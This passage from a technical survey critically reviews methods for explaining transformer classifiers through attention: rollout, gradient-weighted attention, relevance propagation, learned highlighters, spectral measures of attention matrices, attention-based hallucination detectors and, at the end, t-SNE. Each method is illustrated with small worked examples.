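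The high faithfulness scores in the last row are not good evidence for choosing a heatmap per text. Each heatmap is chosen from 784 candidates using the same score that is then reported, and the plain average is one of the candidates, so the chosen heatmap can't score lower than the average. Computing the faithfulness score also requires the classifier's prediction with each token replaced. These predictions already give a leave-one-out score for every token, and those scores would get the highest possible faithfulness score, because their signs are always right and the token with the largest effect always comes first. The method therefore searches for the attention heatmap that most resembles an explanation one already has.

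Choosing one combination for a whole data set and reusing it on new texts is fairer. This barely improved on the plain average for hate speech and film reviews but helped a lot on inference. It also matched the human markings better, with the best average rank of any method for BERT.

No combination was best for most texts. Judged by the human markings, averaging the layers was the best choice in 36% of cases, averaging the heads in 27%, and taking the classification token's row in 43%. Single layers and heads accounted for most of the rest, with none far ahead. Anyone who publishes a heatmap of one head in layer 9 therefore needs a better reason for choosing it than that it looked sensible.

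Some of the 784 can't be faithful, because the classification token's column in the last layer consists almost entirely of weights from rows that the classifier discards. Mylonas and colleagues also tried leaving out the softmax, so that some scores would be negative. For BERT, the plain average then had the worst faithfulness score on every data set. This isn't surprising, because a negative score before the softmax only means a small attention weight, not that the word counts against the label.

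### Attention rollout

Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to solve the problem that attention above the first layer goes to mixtures of words. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A⁽ˡ⁾, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results from the last layer L down to the first:

Ā⁽ˡ⁾ = ½A⁽ˡ⁾ + ½I

R = Ā⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ Ā⁽²⁾ Ā⁽¹⁾.

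The classification token's row of R gives a score for each input token.

Suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer network, "dull" gives 0.8 of its attention to "never" and 0.2 to itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the row for "dull" to 0.4 for "never" and 0.6 for "dull". In the second layer, the classification token attends only to "dull", so its averaged row has 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for "dull". Multiplying the two averaged matrices gives the classification token 0.5 for itself, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for "never" and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for "dull". A heatmap of the classification token's attention in the second layer would show nothing at "never", although some of that word's content reached the token through "dull".

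Rollout accounts for the paths between layers and, roughly, for the residual connection. It gives the residual connection the same weight everywhere, although a token may keep much more of its old content in one layer than in another. Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it still gives one unsigned heatmap for all labels.

Attention rollout's advantage over raw attention depends on the test. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports that Abnar and Zuidema found rollout agreed better with the effects of removing words. Mihaila compared many methods on BERT by how well they recovered the words that people had marked. On SST-2, rollout had an F1 score of 0.133, below both the last layer's raw attention (0.327) and random marking (0.258). On hate speech, rollout and raw attention were almost equal, at 0.356 and 0.362. One possible reason is that rollout includes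 attention to full stops and other sinks that no annotator would mark. Agreement with people's markings measures plausibility, so these scores don't show that rollout is unfaithful.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

A different repair keeps the attention matrices separate and asks how much each weight mattered to the label. Barkan and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight, and replace negative gradients with zero. Averaged over all layers and heads, this gives the matrix

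M = average of A ∘ max(0, G),

where G contains the gradients and ∘ means multiplying cell by cell.

In the simplified example of the headline "Bank sponsors cup final", one head put a weight of 0.5 on "cup" and 0.4 on "Bank". Each word's score is its weight times its gradient, with negative products set to 0. For sport, the gradients are 4 and −1, so "cup" gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and "Bank" gets 0. For business, the gradients are −2 and 3, so "cup" gets 0 and "Bank" gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The two labels now have different heatmaps, as they should. The gradient also depends on the value vector, so an attention sink whose value vector is nearly zero gets a score near zero however much attention it receives.

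Replacing negative gradients with zero makes the heatmap show "bank" as having no effect, even though it counts against sport. In the lower layers, the gradient is also only an estimate of what removing a weight would do.

Eggen and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on which rows of M are used. Barkan and colleagues' method combines all the rows, which on IMDb gave a comprehensiveness of 0.115, worse than the 0.133 of raw attention from the classification token. Using only that token's row of M gave 0.236. This version beat raw attention in all three of Eggen and colleagues' tests on all three data sets. It was about as good as SHAP on SST-2 and somewhat worse on AG News. On IMDb, its comprehensiveness was better than SHAP's 0.178, but its sufficiency was worse, at 0.208 against 0.179.

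Weighting attention by gradients has the best evidence of all the repairs for transformer text classifiers, and it takes little compute: one forward and one backward pass through the network. It improves explanations under several measures, though all of them mask words. Liu and colleagues' sign test also favoured this method, though not on transformer text classifiers.

### Shapley values from attention

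Eggen and colleagues present their version as a Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount the group's total rises when that member joins, taken over all the groups they could join. SHAP treats words as the members and the classifier's output as the total. This requires many predictions, so Eggen and colleagues define the total from the matrix M instead.

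In the version that did so well, a group's total is the sum of its tokens' entries in the classification token's row. A token adds its own entry to any group it joins, so its Shapley value is just that entry. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation only rescales the original scores. The improvement over raw attention must therefore come from the gradients, not the Shapley calculation.

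They also tried totals that depend on pairs of tokens, but these didn't help. On SST-2 sentences of at most 15 tokens, short enough to compute exact results, counting the larger of the two entries for each pair gave a comprehensiveness of 0.172, compared with 0.209 for the simple row. For IMDb, they had to estimate the values from 100 groups per text. With randomly chosen groups, comprehensiveness was 0.059, not far above the 0.039 of a random ranking.

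Explanations based on Shapley values are therefore not necessarily faithful. Shapley values divide a chosen total fairly, but a total made of attention weights may have little to do with the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flow, a relative of rollout that treats attention weights as pipe capacities, also yields Shapley values. Yet in *Order in the Court*, its average tau with the two approximations of SHAP was only 0.17.

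### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues developed in 2015, passes the label's score backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 5 received 6 from one input and 4 from another, it passes back 3 and 2. The total stays the same at every step, so the tokens' scores should add up to the score being explained.

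Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted this to transformers in 2020. Their method passes relevance back to each cell of each attention matrix, multiplies it by the cell's gradient, removes negative products and averages across heads. It then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does. Unlike raw attention, it takes into account the label, the paths between layers, and the parts of the network outside the attention heads. A simpler successor, Generic Attention Explainability, uses attention weights in place of the relevance scores.

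In Mihaila's comparison with human markings, the simpler method had an F1 score of 0.391 on hate speech, against 0.362 for raw attention, a clear difference given margins of error of about 0.007. On SST-2 the scores were 0.350 and 0.327, a difference within the margin of error. A refinement that first masks uninformative heads got the same scores to three decimals. So relevance propagation probably makes heatmaps a bit more plausible, at least on hate speech, but this test can't show whether it makes them more faithful.

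### Learning what people would highlight

Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, replaces fixed rules with a small neural network that learns to predict, from attention weights, which words a person would mark. For each token, it takes two weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, the weight that the classification token puts on the token and the weight that the token puts on the classification token. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 weights into a score between 0 and 1.

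Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks (film reviews, hate speech and grammar) and tested it on the third, in every combination. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked most of the training words for film reviews and grammar, but people marked the test words.

| Method (F1 against human markings) | SST-2 | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
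| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three tasks, even though it had not been trained on the task it was tested on. Part of its lead may come from the scoring, because the other methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens per text, while ExpNet could vary the number. On a measure based only on how tokens were ranked, some gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech. The grammar results are odd, since marking tokens at random beat every method except ExpNet.

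A more basic problem is that half of ExpNet's inputs, the last-layer weights that ordinary tokens put on the classification token, had no influence on the label, so they can't be part of the reason the classifier chose it. Yet on hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights had a higher F1 score than the full version (0.503 against 0.473). The weights evidently help to predict what people will highlight, perhaps because they reflect what earlier layers computed about each word.

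Mihaila defends the use of human markings because deletion tests have weaknesses, such as creating unnatural inputs. Those weaknesses are real, but relying on human markings instead abandons faithfulness altogether. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, whereas people often want an explanation because the classifier got something wrong.

None of these repairs can make a heatmap reliable if someone has trained the model to produce misleading attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that models can be trained to assign little attention to words they rely on.

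### Shifting attention in generative models

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether behaviour follows attention in decoders that generate text. Neither involved a classifier.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tried to make four language models use earlier text better by increasing attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They raised these tokens' attention scores by up to 2 before the softmax, in every head of every layer. With the largest increase, the average attention to such a token five positions back rose from about 0.011 to 0.013 in OPT-1.3B and to 0.014 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

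GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B did up to 2.8 percentage points better at short distances and up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, which roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B got up to 5 points worse, but this figure is based on only two runs.

This is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter. The increases were small in absolute terms. Dangal and Shakya checked them only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. All four models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters. The experiment also changed attention to a whole class of words at once, so a helpful change in one head could have cancelled a harmful one in another.

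They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison suggests the opposite. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention was 90% lower than at five tokens in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% lower in OPT-1.3B. At 80 tokens, LLaMA ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 58.5% of trials, and OPT did so in 84%. OPT kept more of its attention and retrieved better, as one would expect if attention mattered, but two models are too few to establish much either way.

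In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) measured attention without changing it. They gave 50 tasks to Qwen3.5-4B, each requiring a tool that always failed. After several failed attempts, the model received one of five messages, or none, for a total of 300 runs. One message reassured it that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. Another contained the same words in random order.

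The scrambled message drew the most attention, averaging 0.55 against 0.43 for the readable one. But the model gave up in 36% of the runs with the readable message and only 8% of those with the scrambled one, the same rate as with no message. An impersonal version of the reassurance also drew more attention than the readable message, at 0.47, but the model gave up in only 14% of those runs. Santana and Vico think attention followed how surprising the words were.

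The two orderings make a good comparison because their words are identical. It shows that a text can receive a lot of attention without having much effect on what the model does. The model may still have needed to attend to the readable message to act on it, so the comparison doesn't show that this attention was unimportant. The attention figures come from 36 matched tasks and a single layer of one small model, in which only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention.

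## What can the eigenvalues of an attention matrix reveal?

A heatmap of one head has a number for every pair of tokens, which makes 32,041 numbers for a 179-token review. Some researchers reduce each attention matrix to its spectrum instead, which for this review has only 179 numbers. A matrix for three tokens is enough to see what gets lost:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
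|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

This matrix could come from a decoder head, because all the weights above the diagonal are zero. Suppose the tokens' value vectors are the single numbers 0, 2 and 3. The head's outputs are then 0, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9. Each output is 0.3 times the original number, so the list (0, 2, 3) is an eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue 0.3. The list (0, 0, 1) shrinks to 0.1 times its size, so 0.1 is another eigenvalue. The third is 1, because (1, 1, 1) stays the same when every row sums to 1. All attention matrices have this eigenvalue, so it carries no information.

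Singular values measure how much a matrix can change the length of a list, even when the matrix also changes the list's direction. For this matrix they are 1.39, 0.31 and 0.07. The largest is above 1, although no eigenvalue is. For example, the head turns the list (1, 0, 0), which has length 1, into (1, 0.7, 0.6), which has length 1.36.

Noël's graph Laplacian links each pair of tokens by the average of the two attention weights between them. For this matrix, the links are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15, and the Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0.62 and 0.98. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the next one would also be 0 if one of the tokens had no links to the others.

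### Different words, same spectrum

A spectrum can't show which words a head singled out, because renaming the tokens leaves it unchanged. To rename them, one moves the rows and columns of the matrix A together, which gives PAPᵀ, where P is a table of zeros and ones that does the reordering. If v is an eigenvector of A, so that Av = λv, then

(PAPᵀ)(Pv) = PAv = λ(Pv),

because PᵀP leaves v as it was. The new matrix has the same eigenvalue λ, with the entries of the eigenvector in a new order. Singular values and the eigenvalues of the Laplacian also stay the same.

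Suppose that in one BERT head, all six tokens of "slow but never dull" put a weight of 0.9 on "never" and 0.02 on each of the others. In another head, they all put 0.9 on "slow" instead. The heatmaps would suggest opposite explanations for a positive label, but the matrices have the same eigenvalues, so no calculation based only on the eigenvalues can distinguish the heads.

An eigenvector has one entry per token, so one could colour the words of a text by its entries. This would be a new kind of heatmap and would need its own tests of faithfulness.

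### A decoder's eigenvalues are its diagonal

In decoders the loss is greater. A number λ is an eigenvalue of A if the determinant of A − λI is zero, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. For the three-token matrix, this gives

(1 − λ)(0.3 − λ)(0.1 − λ) = 0,

so the eigenvalues are 1, 0.3 and 0.1, the numbers on the diagonal. These are the weights that the tokens put on themselves. How a token divides the rest of its attention among the other tokens has no effect on them. For a 179-token review, the eigenvalues depend on only 179 of the 16,110 weights that a decoder head can set.

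Suppose we swap 0.6 and 0.3 in the last row, so that token 3 attends mainly to token 2 instead of token 1.

| | Original matrix | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Singular values | 1.39, 0.31, 0.07 | 1.30, 0.58, 0.04 |
| Eigenvalues of the Laplacian | 0, 0.62, 0.98 | 0, 0.62, 0.98 |

If token 2 has a value of 10 and the others have 0, the swap doubles the head's output for token 3 from 3 to 6. A classifier built on a decoder usually predicts the label from the last token, so its prediction could change even though the eigenvalues stay the same. Conversely, if tokens 2 and 3 have the same value, shifting some of token 3's attention weight from token 2 to token 3 changes an eigenvalue but not the output.

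The swap does change the singular values, so they contain information about a decoder head that the eigenvalues lack. The Laplacian's eigenvalues stay the same only because there are three tokens. Exchanging two links of a triangle is the same as renaming two of its corners, which isn't generally true of larger networks.

In an encoder, the eigenvalues depend on the whole matrix. If token 1 can attend to later tokens and its row is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the eigenvalues are 1, 0.07 and −0.27. The same swap in the last row changes them to 1, −0.1 and −0.1. BERT's eigenvalues therefore contain more information about its attention than a decoder's do, but they don't show which words receive attention.

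This also means that one can't directly compare the spectra of encoders and decoders. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, consider heads that give every available token the same weight. In an encoder, such a head averages the whole text, so one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0. In a decoder, it averages the text up to each token, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The difference is entirely due to the decoder's rule that tokens can't attend to later ones.

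Li and Yao also study an idealised model of trained heads, in which a few scores are very large. As the text gets longer, the effective number of directions a head preserves stays about constant in an encoder but grows with the logarithm of the length in a decoder. In this model, most of the attention matrix's eigenvalues are close to zero for long texts in both designs.

### Why eigenvalues mislead about depth

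Researchers also use eigenvalues to predict what happens over many layers. If one layer shrinks the differences between tokens to 0.3 times their size, twelve such layers should shrink them to 0.3¹², or about half a millionth, of their original size.

This reasoning is sound for normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular. A triangular matrix is normal only if all its off-diagonal entries are zero. A decoder's attention matrix is triangular, so it is non-normal whenever any token attends to another.

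The prediction can fail badly. In an extreme case, a head makes every token in a 100-token text attend only to the one before it, except the first, which attends to itself. The diagonal of the attention matrix is then a 1 followed by 99 zeros, and these are also its eigenvalues. Judging by the eigenvalues, all differences between tokens should vanish after one layer. But the head only moves everything along by one place. After 98 such layers, the last token still holds the second token's content, and only after the 99th do all tokens hold the first token's content.

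Li measured the size of this error in three trained decoders. With attention alone, all tokens would eventually hold only the first token's content, because the first token can't attend to anything else. Li averaged the heads of each layer, subtracted this end state, and multiplied the remaining matrices together to find how much of the difference between tokens survives. The eigenvalue prediction is the product of the largest remaining eigenvalues, one from each layer.

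| Model | Layers | Predicted from eigenvalues | Measured | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 29 million |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.4 million |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ | 9.7 × 10⁻²² | 130 billion |

The eigenvalues always predict too little survival, by seven to eleven orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for arguments about depth that rely on eigenvalues, but we can conclude less from it about real networks than the ratios suggest. For Llama, both the prediction and the value it is compared with are so small that nothing would survive in practice. The calculation also leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the residual connections. When Li gave the residual connection half the weight in each layer, as attention rollout does, 0.41 of the difference survived all 12 layers of GPT-2,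 and the eigenvalue prediction was too low by a factor of about 300.

Li also concludes that training causes the error, arguing that it disappears if one shuffles the weights within each row. The error nearly disappears for GPT-2, where the ratio falls to 4.8. But for the other two models, the prediction for the shuffled matrices is wrong in the opposite direction, by a factor of about 1,300 for Pythia and 17 million for Llama. Training seems to change the direction of the error rather than cause it, at least in the larger models.

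Li's preferred alternative is the Kreiss constant, which measures how much a matrix can temporarily amplify something that eventually dies out. But before Li subtracted the end state, the constant was 11.314 for every attention matrix in the study, including the shuffled ones. That is the square root of 128, the number of tokens in each text, so the constant reflected only the matrix's size.

After the subtraction, most heads amplified differences less than their shuffled versions did, because so much of their attention goes to sinks. Two heads in GPT-2 amplified them more. Applying either one repeatedly makes a difference between the first two tokens grow to about 16 times its original size, even though the head's eigenvalues are close to zero. But the growth peaks after 19 applications in one head and 64 in the other, and GPT-2 has only 12 layers, each with different heads.

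The Kreiss constant and related measures helped identify heads that attend to the previous token in GPT-2 and Llama. But neither they nor the eigenvalues could predict which heads each model depends on most, and using them to pick the five most important heads worked worse than picking at random. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it is connected to the rest of the network, which no summary of a single matrix can capture. Redundancy would make importance depend on these connections, since two heads can have identical attention matrices while only one has a backup elsewhere.

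### Which way does the information flow?

Many spectral measures also miss the direction of attention. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, so where "dull" attended to "never", "never" now attends to "dull". *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves that no function of a matrix's singular values can distinguish it from its transpose. Neither can any method that first averages the matrix with its transpose, as Noël's does. Ordinary eigenvalues can't either, because a matrix and its transpose have the same determinant.

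Suppose an encoder head processes "slow", "never" and "dull". Each word puts 0.8 of its attention on the next word, or on "slow" in the case of "dull", and 0.1 on itself and on the remaining word. Transposing this matrix gives another possible attention matrix, in which each word attends mainly to the previous one, and "slow" attends mainly to "dull". "Never" draws mainly on "dull" in the first matrix, while "dull" draws mainly on "never" in the second, which seems much more like a network handling negation. All the spectral measures in the table above are the same for both matrices.

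An attention matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can't show which way information flows between tokens. Dahlem and colleagues tested the approach mostly on decoders, where this matters less because information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. In BERT it can flow both ways, and the direction would be useful to know when a sentence contains a negation.

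They suggest also reporting how far the matrix is from being symmetric. This measures how one-sided the attention is but not in which direction, so the two matrices in the example get the same score again. In most of their experiments, this score separated true from false answers only slightly better than chance.

### From a bottleneck to a sink

In most of this work, researchers try to predict something about a model's output, and they often succeed. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) introduces LapEigvals, a detector for hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model gives as if they were true. The researchers thought that a bottleneck in the flow of information might cause hallucinations. Since Laplacians can reveal bottlenecks in networks, they built the detector from a Laplacian's eigenvalues.

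Their Laplacian differs from Noël's. For each token, they take the average weight that it receives from itself and all later tokens. They put these averages on the diagonal and subtract the attention matrix, without averaging it with its mirror image first. The result is still triangular, so its eigenvalues are again the diagonal entries:

eigenvalue of a token = average weight it receives − weight it puts on itself.

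In the three-token matrix, token 1 receives weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.77. Subtracting the weight of 1 that it puts on itself gives a Laplacian eigenvalue of −0.23. The other two eigenvalues are 0. The swap in the last row changes the three eigenvalues to −0.33, 0.15 and 0, whereas it left the ordinary eigenvalues unchanged.

Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the methods that can't distinguish a matrix from its transpose. This seems to be a mistake, because they describe its Laplacian as symmetric. With the formula above, transposing the three-token matrix changes the eigenvalues from −0.23, 0 and 0 to 0, 0.2 and 0.23.

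To train the detector, Binkowski and colleagues had three decoders answer questions from six data sets, and a larger model judged which answers were false. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict those judgments from the largest eigenvalues for every head in every layer. They scored it with AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all models and data sets, LapEigvals scored between 0.693 and 0.889, with the highest score on trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. These are the best results from five settings for the number of eigenvalues.

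They also tried the eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself, which reached 0.843 on the same trivia questions. In a decoder, these eigenvalues are just each token's attention weight on itself. False answers can therefore be predicted fairly well without using the attention weights between different tokens, so we should be careful about what we infer from such a prediction.

A year later, Binkowski and colleagues reinterpreted their own detector. Researchers who study attention sinks call the average weight that a token receives its sink score. The eigenvalues in LapEigvals are therefore sink scores minus the weights that tokens put on themselves, and one can compute them without spectral theory. A new detector, SinkProbe, uses the largest sink scores directly. It beat LapEigvals in 26 of 28 comparisons, usually by less than 0.03, and was the best attention-based detector tested in 23 of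 them.

Part of this improvement may come from the first token, which is the most common sink and which SinkProbe nearly always includes. LapEigvals will often leave it out because it keeps only the largest eigenvalues. A decoder's first token always puts a weight of 1 on itself, so its eigenvalue in LapEigvals can never be above 0.

LapEigvals predicted false answers just as well before anyone knew that it was measuring sinks, so its accuracy was never evidence for a bottleneck. Likewise, SinkProbe's accuracy isn't evidence that sinks cause hallucinations. Binkowski and colleagues agree, calling sink scores a "correlational signal", and suggest changing the sinks to see whether the model makes fewer false statements.

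### The length of the text

Eigenvalues can also predict an outcome just because they depend on the text's length. In the decoder head without preferences, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They average 0.29 for a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 for one of 100 tokens, although the head does the same thing in both. If longer film reviews tended to be negative, this average would predict the label even though it had nothing to do with how the classifier chose it.

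Dahlem and colleagues found that answer length is a large confound in hallucination detection. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a popular set of true and false answers. It gave 0.74 on MedHallu, a medical data set, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In GPT-2, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian had a correlation of 0.78 with length.

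To control for length, they compared only answers of similar length and removed any remaining linear trend. This lowered the AUROC by up to 0.28, more than half the distance between a perfect score and chance. Some spectral measures still worked well. The best, based on the second singular values of Pythia-160M, scored 0.84 on HaluEval after controlling for length.

These controlled scores are somewhat inflated, because Dahlem and colleagues used the correct labels to decide whether a high or a low value should count as a sign of a false answer. The direction differed between data sets. For example, conductance, which is low when attention forms a bottleneck between two parts of the text, tended to be low for false answers on HaluEval and high for false answers on MedHallu. Someone who learned from HaluEval that low conductance indicates a false answer would be wrong more often than right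 on MedHallu.

The published scores for LapEigvals and SinkProbe have no such control for length. Length may bias these scores less, because the models wrote their own answers, while Dahlem and colleagues used ready-made answers, and the false ones were often much longer. Dahlem and colleagues didn't rerun either detector, so their results don't show how much of either detector's performance comes from length.

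### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël's study of mathematical proofs reports some of the most impressive results in this field, and its controls are better than most. Noël ran 454 proofs through seven decoders. The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A single threshold on one spectral measure separated valid from invalid proofs with 86 to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. Always guessing "invalid" would be right about 57% of the time.

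Noël chose the measure, the layer and the threshold on the same proofs used to test them. When Noël instead made these choices on part of the data and tested them on the rest, accuracy was 83 to 86%. With a single fixed split, it was 74 to 84%. Accuracy stayed high for both short and long proofs, so proof length is unlikely to explain it.

Authorship is a more worrying confound, since people wrote the valid proofs and language models wrote the invalid ones. To rule it out, Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas. The spectral measures changed in the expected direction, with a large average effect of 1.10 standard deviations for the main measure. A comparison of 16 sound and 16 faulty proofs, all written by models, was less convincing because only one measure differed significantly. Noël calls this evidence suggestive.

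The labels are the weakest part. When the spectral method classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël often found that the proof was sound and Lean had run out of time or lacked a library. Noël relabelled 33 to 51 such proofs per model as valid and reported the main results with the new labels. Correcting labels only where they contradict the method is bound to raise its accuracy. Noël also had two people audit 51 of the relabelled proofs. They classed 14% as incomplete, with output stating that the model had failed, so it is hard to see how these could count as valid.

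Even if the labels were perfect, one couldn't attribute the result to attention alone, because the measure that worked best for most models combines the Laplacian with the hidden states. It is roughly the share of the hidden states' variation that occurs between strongly linked tokens, so the difference between valid and invalid proofs could come from the hidden states.

The method can help select correct proofs. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts at each proof, choosing one at random gave a correct proof 22.4% of the time. Choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability raised this to 29.8%, and choosing by the spectral measure raised it to 34.2%. The signal was much weaker for mathematics in ordinary language. On one sample, the spectral threshold was right 77.1% of the time, while always guessing the more common class would have been right 76.6% of the time. Noël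 describes the method as a diagnostic based on correlation and says the claims "do not extend to unstructured text", which would include film reviews.

### A spectral explanation that failed

All of these methods use spectra to predict something. In 2024, Teo and Nguyen made a bolder proposal that would have given eigenvectors a role in explaining what a head computes. They argued that attention is a form of kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, and kernel PCA does this after transforming the vectors nonlinearly. If so, training should make a head's value vectors encode the eigenvectors of a particular matrix of similarities between its keys.

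Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, compared the value vectors that the theory predicts with the actual ones in ten trained image transformers, covering every head in every layer and using 100 images. None of the 114,000 comparisons matched within a small tolerance. Even when they paired the columns of the predicted and actual value matrices in the most favourable way, the average cosine similarity was at most 0.32, where 1 means identical directions.

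Teo and Nguyen had reported eigenvalues averaging about 40, with a maximum of 648, but Sarıtaş and Yıldız found averages below 0.0001. The size of this gap is uncertain because Sarıtaş and Yıldız had to standardise the data to make the calculation stable, which changes the eigenvalues. Teo and Nguyen had also shown that the theory's error falls during training. Sarıtaş and Yıldız traced most of this drop to the head's output vectors getting shorter, which reduces the error whether or not the theory is right.

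They report similar results for language models. The failure doesn't affect LapEigvals or Noël's method, which use different matrices and don't rely on this theory. But Teo and Nguyen's proposal was specific enough for someone to test it inside a network, unlike the idea that false answers come from a bottleneck.

### What this means for a text classifier

Hardly any of this work concerns text classifiers. Li, Noël, and Binkowski and colleagues (in both of their papers) studied decoders that generate text. Sarıtaş and Yıldız mainly used image classifiers. Dahlem and colleagues did include BERT, but they had it read true and false answers rather than assign labels. With length controlled, their main spectral measures scored between 0.54 and 0.63 for BERT on the three data sets, not far above chance (0.5). A detector that used BERT's hidden states did better, at 0.62 to 0.72.

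A spectral measure might still predict when a BERT classifier will label a film review positive. This could be useful, for instance to flag reviews on which the classifier behaves unusually. Before treating the measure as a clue to how the classifier works, one should check whether review length, attention to separators or each token's attention to itself predicts the label equally well. In the studies above, simple quantities like these often accounted for much of what had looked like a spectral result.

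One can test whether a classifier's prediction depends on more than the spectrum by changing an attention matrix without changing its spectrum. In a decoder, swapping two weights in the same row, both to the left of the diagonal, preserves all the eigenvalues. In BERT, one can swap two words' rows and columns in a head's attention matrix while leaving the value vectors where they are, which preserves both the eigenvalues and the singular values. If the probability of "positive" changes, the prediction depended on something about the head's attention other than its spectrum.

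## What does t-SNE preserve, and what does it invent?

A t-SNE plot shows many texts at once, unlike a heatmap or a spectrum. The algorithm places each text as a point using only the distances between the texts' vectors, which are usually hidden states. People add the labels afterwards as colours, so the labels don't affect where the points go.

Suppose t-SNE is given the hidden states of four film reviews, two positive and two negative. The two positive reviews are at a distance of 1 from each other, as are the two negative ones, and each positive review is at a distance of 10 from each negative one. The algorithm uses squared distances, which are 1 within a pair and 100 between the pairs.

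### Turning distances into neighbours

The first step converts each point's distances into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points except i. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on point i, and σᵢ is its width. A small σᵢ gives nearly all the probability to the nearest point, and a large one spreads it evenly.

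Users set σᵢ indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). A point with m equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of m. For each point, the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces the chosen perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, but four reviews need a smaller one, so we can use 2. The search then ends at σ = 5.08 for every review. For each review, the probability is 0.773 for the other review with the same label and 0.1135 for each of the remaining two.

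The algorithm then combines the two directions into one number per pair of points, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. In the example, pᵢⱼ is 0.193 within a pair and 0.028 between pairs.

### Placing the points

The map has similarities of its own. For points placed at yᵢ and yⱼ, the similarity is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

The algorithm looks for positions that make the q's match the p's. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which is 0 only if the two sets match exactly.

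A map can match the similarities between the four reviews exactly by putting both positive reviews on one spot and both negative ones on another, 2.41 units away. Before the division by the total, two reviews on the same spot have a similarity of 1, and two on different spots have 1 / (1 + 2.41²) = 0.147. The similarities in the data have the same ratio, 0.1135 / 0.773 = 0.147. So the best possible map shows a distance of 0 where the data had 1, and 2.41 where the data had 10.

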